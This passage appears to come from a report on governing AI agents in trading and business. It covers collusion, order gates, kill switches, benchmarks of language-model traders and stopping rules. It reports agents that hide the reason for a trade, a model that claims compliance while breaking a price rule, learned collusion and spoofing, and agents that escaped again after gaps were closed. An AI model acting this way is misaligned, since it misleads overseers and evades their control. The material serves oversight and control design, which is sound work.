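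What agents write is poor evidence of what they do or why. GPT-4 made a trade and hid its reason. Many of Tran and Yu's pricing agents wrote about price wars that they never started. A firm that searches its agents' notes for talk of collusion could miss an agent that uses a price trigger without mentioning it, and could investigate one that writes about collusion but never acts on it.

### Whether it has happened in a real market

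None of these studies documents learning agents colluding or manipulating prices on a live exchange on their own. Dou and colleagues cite evidence of collusion among human traders, including the Nasdaq dealers of the early 1990s, but their evidence about algorithms comes from simulations. Goldstein says researchers don't have data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't easily look for such behavior in market records.

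The lack of a known case is therefore only weak reassurance. The learning bias would be especially hard to find because it involves no messages or retaliation. Its only trace is orders somewhat smaller than competition would produce, and an outsider can't tell how large competitive orders would have been without knowing what information the traders had.

A firm has its own agent's training records and the information behind each order, and it can copy the agent into a simulated market and force a rival to deviate. If the agent retaliates, the firm has found a behaviour that could sustain collusion, even if the agent has never faced a rival that responds in kind. If it doesn't retaliate, the firm should still check whether larger orders would have earned more, because an agent with the learning bias would pass the retaliation test.

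## Controls on trading agents and what they catch

A firm can test its trading agent for signs of collusion, but it can't foresee everything the agent will do once it trades at real prices. The firm can still check every order, because they reach an exchange only through software that the firm or its broker runs. Market rules have long required such checks, since ordinary trading programs also make expensive mistakes quickly.

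In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010, covers brokers with access to an exchange. In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, requires of firms that trade by algorithm. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 mentions AI. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which explains how supervisors should apply the European rules and recommends that firms cover AI in their existing annual self-assessment.

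ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program decides any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, such as its price, size or timing. Having a person approve the order doesn't exempt the firm from the rules on algorithmic trading.

### From the agent to the exchange

Suppose a small firm's agent makes markets in a share that trades at about $100. The first gate compares the price of each order with the market price. If the firm allows 5% either way, the gate rejects an offer to buy at $1,000, which the agent might send after misplacing a decimal point. The next gate limits the size of a single order, say to 2,000 shares, or about $200,000. Both sets of rules require limits on price and size. RTS 6 also requires a limit on the number of messages a firm sends. It requires a throttle as well, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns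 it back on.

An agent stuck in a loop could still send one 2,000-share order after another, each within the limits. A position cap of $2 million stops it after ten orders. The cap has to count unfilled orders as well as shares the firm already holds, because a sudden price move can fill all the unfilled orders at once. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and block orders that would exceed them. ESMA similarly says that when a program splits a large order into pieces, the firm must check the running total as well as each piece.

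ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and changing one should involve the risk and compliance staff. ESMA's briefing draws on a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader was able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

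Another gate prevents self-matches, in which a firm trades with itself. The agent might be offering shares at $100.02, decide that the price will rise, and send an order to buy at $100.02 without withdrawing its offer. The exchange would then match the two orders and report a trade, although no shares had changed owners. Other traders might mistake the trade for real demand. The gate can reject the new order or cancel the old one. If the firm runs several agents, the gate has to compare orders across all of them.

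| Control | US rules | EU rules | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | Required by Rule 15c3-5 | Required by RTS 6 | Many small, normally priced mistakes |
| Position cap | Credit or capital thresholds | Market and credit risk limits | Losses and misconduct on a small position |
| Self-match prevention | Brokers must have procedures to prevent patterns of self-trades | Deliberate self-trades can be market manipulation | Trades arranged with another firm |
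| Surveillance | Staff receive immediate reports of trades | Automated search for manipulation | Patterns that nobody has described |
| Kill switch | Not named in Rule 15c3-5 | Required by RTS 6 | Whatever happens before someone uses it |

Surveillance examines the record afterwards for patterns that a check on a single order can't reveal. Spoofing, for example, may appear as large orders that the agent repeatedly cancels soon after trading in the opposite direction. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, because they update their offers whenever the price moves. An alert is therefore a reason to look at the agent's inputs and earlier orders, and does not by itself prove manipulation.

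Under RTS 6, alerts about possible manipulation can wait until the next trading day, since investigating them takes time, but alerts about trading that is going out of control must reach staff within five seconds.

### Why stopping has to be fast

A faulty software update nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders. The eighth still contained an old function, unused for years, which the new orders accidentally switched on. The function no longer kept track of how many shares it had already bought or sold for each customer, so it kept sending orders.

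In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a monitor that took 30 minutes to notify staff, the longest OpenAI aims to take for its coding agents, would have allowed a loss of roughly $300 million.

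Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders in roughly one second, long before anyone found the cause. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

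No AI was involved, and the fault was simple enough for an engineer to find by reading the code. The cause of a learning agent's behaviour may take much longer to find, so it is even more important that staff can stop the agent without understanding what went wrong.

RTS 6 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. The switch belongs in the software that sends orders to the exchange, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stop, and switching off the model would leave its old orders in the market. According to ESMA, a firm that rents its trading software must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help.

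The switch doesn't sell the shares the firm already holds. If the market maker's agent holds 20,000 shares when someone stops it, a 5% fall in the price costs the firm $100,000 while staff decide how to sell them. The position cap therefore limits losses both before and after the stop.

### What the gates did to two Claude models

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such controls on language-model agents with legitimate jobs in 1,680 simulated 12-minute trading sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons any orders were rejected, then replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (standard units of trading) at low cost or to make a market without holding more than 30 lots.

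Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which a model trades with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it had no gates and no reminder about proper conduct. When the researchers added gates that included self-match prevention, no session produced an alert.

The gates reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. This measure counts the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, so it shows how much real market making the agent did. Most of the reduction probably came from a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote at once. Of the 89 orders that the gates rejected, 63 broke that limit and only 16 would have matched the agent's own orders. A gate that checked only for self-matches would have removed the same alerts, probably with a much smaller loss of fills.

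A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 in 30 to 2, with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which cut its two-sided fills by about a fifth and did not detectably reduce alerts. Because the effect differed between the two models, a firm would have to test such a reminder on its own model. Testing need not be expensive, since all 1,680 sessions together cost $18.60 in model fees.

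### Why zero alerts do not prove compliance

The gated sessions could not produce any self-match alerts, however careless the agent was, because the gate rejected any order that would trade against one of the agent's own. The same applies to limits on order size. If a gate limits an agent's waiting orders to twice the normal amount on offer, a detector that looks for three times that amount will never raise an alert. Nandi and colleagues prove this for their own rules, but it applies whenever a gate is stricter than the detector behind it.

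To learn how the agent behaves, the firm has to count the orders it attempts. Sonnet's 16 rejected orders show that it was still trying to trade with itself, and that its record was clean because the gate blocked those orders. If the firm later replaced the gate with a faulty one, the self-matches would return. The firm can test the detector by switching off the gate and feeding the detector recorded examples of manipulation, much as the retailer plants bad refunds.

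The ungated sessions are better evidence. The two models completed most of about 600 sessions without gates, and none set off the rules for spoofing. By the 3/n rule, this suggests that at most about 0.5% of sessions would contain the patterns those rules detect. But the researchers reused a few dozen market scenarios, so the sessions were not independent and the true limit may be several times higher.

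The conduct rules also missed some forms of manipulation that an automated search found in the simulator. Sonnet refused to take part in the search in all 240 rounds in which the researchers asked it, but a simple search program found these forms without its help. A second detector, which had learned from examples instead of following written rules, caught all 2,400 sessions that the rules had missed.

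That perfect score is less impressive because the detector had learned from the same family of patterns that the search used. The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker, so a firm with many market-making agents might soon ignore its alerts.

Large market makers also bore much of the burden of the gates. A limit on how often traders could cancel orders reduced one large market maker's volume by about 9%. A cap on waiting orders at twice the normal amount hardly affected programs that bought or sold steadily, but halving that cap shut out the large market makers almost completely. Setting the cap too low would also hurt other investors, because they would have fewer offers to trade against.

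All this took place in a simple simulated market with one agent and one asset. It shows how to test a control and how a test can mislead, but a firm can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would break a rule on a real exchange.

### Agents that state a rule and break it

A firm might hope to rely less on gates by giving its agent the rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. Its agents started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days, under rules based on those of real markets. Software checked each order and rejected any that broke a rule or that the agent couldn't afford.

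| Model | Orders rejected | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions without any orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

GPT-6 Astra had the fewest rejections, but it sent no orders in more than 40% of its sessions, and the researchers counted each of those sessions as having no rejections. A firm comparing agents by rejection rate alone might choose the one that trades least.

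Some rejections were partly due to the standard prompt, which left out facts that the checker used, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. But in the sessions the researchers could compare, rejection rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Fable when the agents were given those facts.

One older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stated a price rule correctly and broke it in the same reply. The simulated Chinese market did not allow trades more than 10% away from the previous day's price. The agent wrote that the share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then placed a sell order at that price and said the order complied with every rule. The checker rejected the order, but a reviewer who read only that claim would have approved it.

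*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that traded shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money at live market prices. The models made decisions every four hours for 30 days in April and May. They had to follow a list of trading rules and state which ones they had checked. Depending on the model, 61% to 89% of decisions complied with the strict rules, such as a limit on how much of the portfolio could be in one asset. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke that limit because they added up their holdings wrongly, not because they ignored it.

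DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, obeyed the strict rules in 88% of decisions, but it often gave little sign of having checked them and sometimes relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. Some of its compliance may therefore have been luck. A firm could not have seen these problems from profits alone, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7%, although GPT-5.4 obeyed the strict rules in only 68% of decisions. These models date from early 2026 or before, but the newer ones in ReguSim still sent orders that broke the rules.

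Both studies support leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. A program with access to the firm's holdings can calculate, without input from the agent, whether an order would break a limit.

Seeing the agent's reasoning can make a second model worse at checking its orders. Luo and colleagues gave four models 128 orders that the software had rejected and asked whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw only the order, the rules and the account, and 19 when it also saw the agent's reasoning. Telling it to check each rule explicitly reduced the 19 to 2. The other three models did not clearly get worse when they saw the reasoning, so a firm should test its own monitor with and without it.

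Language models were also mediocre at spotting manipulation in trading records. Given 900 marked records with neutral account names, half of them manipulative, Kimi K3 found 92% of the manipulative ones, but about 40% of its flags were wrong. Claude Fable found 75%, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. All four models did significantly better when the names hinted at an account's role. A simple statistical model found 90%, and about one in ten of its flags was wrong.

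The comparison favours the statistical model, which had learned from 900 similar examples while the language models were given none. But a trading firm can create examples too, and a small statistical model is much cheaper to run on every order. Far fewer than half of all records in real trading are manipulative, so a much larger share of any detector's flags would be wrong there than in the test.

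### Intent, effect and agreement

When surveillance finds a suspicious pattern, its legality may depend on what someone intended. American law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first trader criminally convicted of spoofing. Prosecutors could show his intent because the programmer he had hired to build his software testified that Coscia wanted some of the orders to act like decoys.

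A learning agent with the goal of maximising profit may discover the same pattern, and then prosecutors have no such conversation to put before a jury. They would have to look for a person who knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. Ignored alerts could help by showing when the firm found out. Regulators can also accuse a firm of failing to supervise its trading, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended to manipulate the market.

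European law depends more on an order's effect. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, other traders a false signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can fine a trader without proving intent, although the trader has a defence if it shows both a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Criminal cases in Europe generally require intent.

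Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute under either system. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements and other deliberate coordination between firms. If two agents each learn from prices to hold back their orders, there is no agreement and perhaps no offence, even if investors lose money. Firms that knowingly used shared software to coordinate their trading would have a much weaker defence.

The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, accepts in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that self-learning algorithms may spoof or collude without anyone intending it, but it holds firms fully accountable for what their systems do. If agents begin to trade more independently, AFM wants each one to have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Agents created by another agent would have the same regulatory status as their parent.

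This kind of accountability determines who is responsible for an offence, but the authorities still have to show that one took place. The AFM report is exploratory and creates no new duties, but existing law already takes the same position on bought or rented software. ESMA says that a firm using another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the trading rules. A trading firm therefore can't avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming the developer of its language model, though it may be able to recover losses from the developer under their contract.

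The firm needs records to show that it met those duties. AFM suggests recording each model's version, its retraining history, any changes to its goal, and every staff intervention. Retraining can weaken the limits on an agent's conduct, so AFM also wants firms to show that those limits still work afterwards. ESMA considers it good practice to retest after retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested.

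ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm with such a tool can still keep the information behind each order and rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the agent places the same large order whether or not it has any shares to sell, for example, the firm learns that the order didn't depend on having them, which the agent's own account might not reveal.

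### Agents that trade for customers

Ordinary investors can now use trading agents too. Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers connect an AI agent to their accounts and turn off the requirement to approve each trade. European brokers that offer similar connections require the customer's approval.

Under the American arrangement, the customer has more to do at the beginning and less afterwards. The customer has to decide how much money the agent may use, because nobody will look at the individual trades. Under the European arrangement, the customer can stop a mistake, but only if the requests are few enough to read carefully.

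A broker's own controls do little to protect the customer in either case. They can block an order that the customer can't pay for or that is far from the market price. They won't stop an agent that makes 100 affordable trades and loses $10 on each, which would use up a fifth of a $5,000 account. A separate account with a small balance would limit that loss, whether or not the customer approves every trade.

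Approval by each customer also doesn't prevent many customers from making the same trade at once. If one model suggests that 50,000 people sell the same share on the same morning, the price may collapse even if each of them carefully approves a sensible trade.

### When many agents react alike

The same problem can arise among professional firms with excellent controls. Suppose 20 firms each cap their agent's position at $50 million. Their agents run on similar models, read the same headline and sell everything. Every firm stays within its limits, but the market must absorb up to $1 billion of sales in a few seconds. As prices fall, other agents may sell too.

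AFM illustrates the danger with a false post on the social network X in April 2025 claiming that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 index of American shares swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The episode shows how quickly markets react to an unreliable source, but it is weak evidence about AI agents because human traders and simple news-reading programs could have produced the same swing.

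In her June speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But she expected this could change quickly, and warned that agents reacting in the same way to the same trigger could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything agents do.

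The Bank of England is therefore helping to build a simulated market to study the problem. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements announced in June with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, will have language models manage investment portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out when the models make the same choices and what makes this more or less likely. The announcement gave no results, so the size of the risk is still largely a matter of argument.

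A single firm can examine part of the risk by showing the same news to its agent and to several widely available models, and counting how often they would make the same trade. If they nearly always agree, the firm should assume that competitors will be selling when it wants to sell, and lower its position cap accordingly. But it can't see how much its competitors own or which models they use, so it can't calculate how far the price would fall.

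Only an exchange or a public authority can stop everyone from trading. American exchanges already halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, except late in the day. Breeden raised, as a question for research, whether markets also need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market when AI models are faulty, but she did not propose a particular design.

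To stop only faulty agents, the authorities would need to know which orders came from them. European firms already have to record a code identifying the algorithm behind an order, but the code doesn't show which language model the algorithm runs on. Halting all trading is simpler but can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Many investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. On the system's fourth day, the market was open for less than half an hour, and the authorities abandoned it that evening.

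## Deciding when to withdraw trust and when to restore it

Stock exchanges halt trading at thresholds published in advance. A firm that runs an AI agent has to choose its own threshold for stopping the agent. Without one, the firm is likely to base its trust on whatever the agent did most recently.

### How firms' confidence moved in 2026

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed firms about AI agents in June, July and August. In July, 75% of respondents whose firms deploy autonomous agents said they already let some agents change live systems without human review, or were building towards it within a year. Plumb reports that by August this share had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%. The share that had seen a tested system fail in front of customers rose from 50% in June to 61% in August.

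VentureBeat got these figures from a separate, small, self-selected group each month. Only 140 people answered in August, about 118 of them at firms with agents. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. OpenAI's late-July disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion may have made firms more cautious, but the survey doesn't establish the cause.

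July may also have been a peak. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the June share at 66% of 157 firms. A fall from 66% to 56% could be due to chance in samples this small. But if the June figure included firms without agents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and sampling error alone would not explain the fall.

Companies that sell AI products or advice paid for most of the other surveys, and their questions differ too much for the answers to show a trend. In July 2025, only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted AI agents with core processes, according to a study sponsored by the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 survey for the software company SAS, 66% of 2,700 decision-makers said they trusted agentic AI (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*, 2026). The second question was much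 easier to answer with a yes, so the difference probably doesn't mean that trust rose elevenfold in a year.

Bluewin's *Study* reports that the consultancy Akkodis found technology leaders' confidence in their ability to scale up AI fell from 82% in 2024 to 48% in 2026.

Firms can lose confidence in agents and still rely on them. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 leaders at organisations that use agents, and 41% said their agents make or approve important business decisions. Yet 55% named agents' reliability or judgment among their three biggest barriers to deployment. Tata Consultancy Services, which also sells AI services, asked a stricter question and got a much lower figure than EY's 41%. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that 10% of firms let agents decide alone across several business functions.

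In another survey, which the consultancy Avanade promoted, 45% of 3,600 managers believed their people use AI output without checking it (Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). Most leaders also expect to rely on agents more. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% predicted that most of their agents would be generally autonomous within four years.

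### Why confidence falls too far or too little

People can be quick to abandon a machine that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had first seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

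Later experiments qualify this result. The same three researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of them had not seen the algorithm err, so the findings are compatible. People may start with a lot of trust in a machine and lose it quickly. All these experiments tested individuals making forecasts, and a firm with records and a budget may behave differently.

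A firm that overreacts to a failure can end up with a worse process. If the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and the clerks get 2% wrong, going back to the clerks quadruples the errors. Vivid failures make overreaction more likely. A customer at a Taco Bell drive-through once ordered 18,000 cups of water, and the restaurant's AI system entered the order. TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong* reports that the chain's parent company has used such systems for more than 2 million orders. One absurd order among so many is almost no evidence about the failure rate, but it does show that nobody had capped the quantity, which is easy to fix.

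People can also lose too little confidence in a system, because they check it less after a period without apparent problems. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The testers who approved more dangerous commands late in a session may have become less attentive in the same way.

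Checking an AI system less makes its record look better, because reviewers find fewer of its failures. Suppose a manager cuts the weekly sample from 400 decisions to 50 after ten weeks in which it showed no failures. If the failure rate then rises to 2%, the smaller sample will contain no failures in 36% of weeks, and the manager may take each of those weeks as a reason to check even less.

A bad experience doesn't always make firms more careful. In VentureBeat's July survey of 108 firms, those whose agents had passed testing and then failed were moving faster to remove human review, according to the business news digest Renascence. Perhaps the firms that use agents most have more failures and more reason to automate.

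### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Writing the rule before the agent goes live guards against both errors. The smaller retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and saves $40,000 before errors, and each wrong refund costs $300. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the retailer still gains $25,000 a month. It breaks even at about 1.3% and loses $20,000 a month at 2%. The retailer therefore considers 0.5% acceptable and wants to guard against a rate of 2%.

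Each week, a clerk rechecks a random 400 of the agent's roughly 2,300 decisions. On average the sample should contain two failures if the rate is 0.5%, and eight if it is 2%. The count varies by chance, and when the average is m, the probability of exactly k failures is approximately:

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The chance of six or more failures is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for zero to five. It is about 1.7% when m is 2, and about 81% when m is 8. A retailer that acts on six or more failures will therefore have a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. It will catch the worse rate within one week four times out of five, and within two weeks 96% of the time.

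| Weekly sample | Act on | False alarms if the rate is 0.5% | Weeks in which a 2% rate is caught | Weekly cost at $4 a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 or more failures | 1.9% | 57% | $800 |
| 400 | 6 or more | 1.7% | 81% | $1,600 |
| 700 | 9 or more | 1.0% | 94% | $2,800 |
| 1,000 | 11 or more | 1.4% | 99% | $4,000 |

The last column assumes that rechecking a decision costs as much as making it. Going from 400 checks to 1,000 costs another $2,400 a week. The retailer then discovers a rise to 2% about a quarter of a week sooner on average, which saves roughly $2,300 in errors each time. The larger sample would pay for itself only if the agent got that much worse almost every week. But the retailer could use it for a week or two after a model update or a change to the instructions, when a rise in errors is most likely.

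The rule is much less likely to detect a small deterioration. With 400 checks, it detects a rise in the failure rate to 1% in only about 21% of weeks. If the clerk overlooks half the failures, it detects a true rate of 2% just as rarely, because the sample then appears to show 1%.

Someone who sees six failures can usually find a reason to discount one of them, such as a confusing customer or an unclear policy. When the retailer sets the threshold, it should therefore also define what counts as a failure and name the person who has to act when the count reaches six.

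### When one failure is enough

The weekly count treats every failure as a $300 mistake. If the agent sends one customer's bank details to another, or makes a payment that hits the $10,000 cap, the retailer should stop the agent without waiting for five more failures. The sample covers about one decision in six, so it would probably miss such an event, and the retailer has to learn of it from complaints, its accounts or its monitor.

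A single severe failure can also be strong evidence about how often such failures happen. Suppose the retailer believed that the agent would leak private data once in a million decisions, but the agent leaks some in its first 10,000. If the retailer's estimate was right, the chance of a leak that early was about 1%. The retailer may have been unlucky, but more likely its estimate was too low. Whatever made the leak possible is probably still there, as the misplaced token at PocketOS would have been if nobody had cancelled it.

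The list of severe failures should be short and specific. If it includes everything that might embarrass the firm, the agent will stop so often that managers start making exceptions.

### From the alarm to the restart

When the weekly count is high, the retailer should narrow the agent's powers at once, but it may not need to switch the agent off. The retailer can disable the payment tool, so the agent drafts refunds and clerks issue them. If every failure involved a gift card, clerks can take over those claims and leave the rest to the agent. After a severe failure, the retailer should stop everything, including payments the agent has approved that have not yet gone out, because nobody knows how far the problem extends.

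If the agent's error rate rises to 2% about once a year, roughly half the alarms will be false, because chance alone causes false alarms nearly as often. While the agent is limited to drafting, clerks can check another 400 decisions from the same week. A second high error count would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

Next, someone has to preserve the evidence before engineers change anything. That means copying the logs, the instructions, the model's version number and the state of the order database, and asking the developer to keep its own records. An engineer who rewrites the instructions in a hurry may fix the fault but lose the best chance of finding out what it was.

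Undoing the damage means correcting failures outside the sample too. If the clerk found eight failures among 400 decisions, the other 1,900 that week probably contain about 38 more. The retailer should first review the decisions that most resemble the eight, then work back to the last week with a normal number of failures. It should pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, but chasing small overpayments may cost more than it recovers.

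The people affected need to hear about the failure before the investigation ends. A customer whose bank details have leaked can watch for fraud only after learning of the leak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities after learning of it. The AI system's developer should also hear early, because other firms using the system may have the same problem.

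To find the cause, the retailer can rerun the failed cases several times, changing one thing at a time. It can restore the old model first, then the old instructions, then the old version of each tool. If the failures persist after each change, the claims themselves may have changed. For example, a new kind of fraud can raise the failure rate even if the agent works exactly as it did before.

The retailer then retests the repaired agent. The failed cases belong in the set it reruns after every change, but the retest also needs new cases. Suppose the retailer tries 1,000 new cases and passes the agent if it fails no more than seven. Seven failures give a 95% upper limit of 1.3% on the failure rate, just below the point where the agent stops paying for itself. An agent whose true failure rate is back at 0.5% will pass about 87% of the time, and one still at 2% will almost never pass.

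This standard is stricter than the stopping rule, which tolerates up to five failures in 400. If the two were the same, the retailer would switch an agent near the threshold off and on every few weeks. Passing also counts for less if nobody found the cause of the fault, because the retailer can't tell what might bring it back. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents got out again a day after the company had closed the known gaps and resumed testing.

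The retailer should restore the agent's access in the same stages as the first release. The larger weekly sample is worth the extra effort during this period. If the agent fails the retest twice, or the same fault returns, the retailer can permanently limit it to drafting, where a wrong answer mostly wastes a clerk's time.

It is unclear how many firms learn from incidents in this way. IBM, which sells AI and consulting, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives, 80% of whom said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders within a year. Of those organisations, 40% had changed their AI governance policy in response. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* points out that the others may have repaired software or trained staff without changing a policy.

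### Klarna's partial withdrawal

Firms often withdraw customer-service AI agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders for the communications software company Sinch, in which 74% had shut down or rolled back such an agent because of governance failures. The share was 81% among firms that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch attributes the higher share to these firms noticing failures sooner, but they may also run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one.

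In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, did the work of 700 full-time staff, and matched them on customer satisfaction. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna kept the assistant for routine enquiries and gave people the more complicated ones.

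Klarna hasn't published failure rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how bad the service had become or whether the new division of work fixed it. But the launch figures suggest how a firm could miss such a problem. If most enquiries are routine, average satisfaction can stay high while customers with difficult disputes get poor answers. Counting failures separately for each kind of enquiry would show which kinds to take away from the assistant.

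Reversals like this may be fairly common. IBTimes UK also cites a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers, 32% of whom said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The survey was by Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when firms hire. Klarna had time to recruit, but a firm in the middle of an incident doesn't.

### Fallback staff and rehearsed shutdowns

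If the larger retailer's agent stops, deciding its 2,000 daily claims by hand will take 67 hours a day, which is more than eight clerks can work in eight-hour shifts. Three clerks can decide 720 claims a day, so if the retailer has kept only three, nearly 9,000 customers will be waiting after a week. The retailer needs to know which other staff it can borrow, and those staff need practice deciding claims. It can keep clerks in practice by sending them a random share of claims all year.

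A firm may need its fallback even when its agent has worked perfectly. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* mentions that a US government order in 2026 led to the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sostav reports that only 7% of the firms in the Tata survey had a company-wide plan for keeping work going while changing AI suppliers. A second supplier's model helps only if the firm has already tested it with the firm's own instructions and tools.

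Survey estimates of how many firms can switch off an agent vary widely with the question asked. The table includes figures from EY and from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff that also sells training. It also includes figures from DigiCert and Dataiku, which both sell products for managing or securing AI. DigiCert's figure comes from IT-Online's *Enterprises fall victim to AI security risks* (2026), and Dataiku's comes from Gulf News.

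| Survey | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | A formal or informal process for revoking access when an AI system is compromised | 86% |
| EY | The ability to halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% |
| ISACA | The ability to halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident | 32% |
| ISACA | A documented shutdown process that they test regularly | 12% |
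| Dataiku | The ability to find and contain a bad agent across all their systems within one to two hours | 10% |

An informal process may only mean knowing whom to call. Dataiku asked about stopping every system in the company, which is much harder than stopping one agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by shutting off just one.

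Much of the disagreement may also come from guessing. When ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system, 56% didn't know. Among those who gave a time, about four in five said within an hour, which is closer to EY's result. The executives in EY's survey may have been more willing to answer.

The 12% in ISACA's poll is the most useful figure in the table, because it counts only firms that regularly test their procedure. Rehearsals seem to be rare. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026), 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident. In a separate survey by the incident-response company CYGNVS and the insurance broker Marsh, 46% of respondents planned to improvise their response (SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption*).

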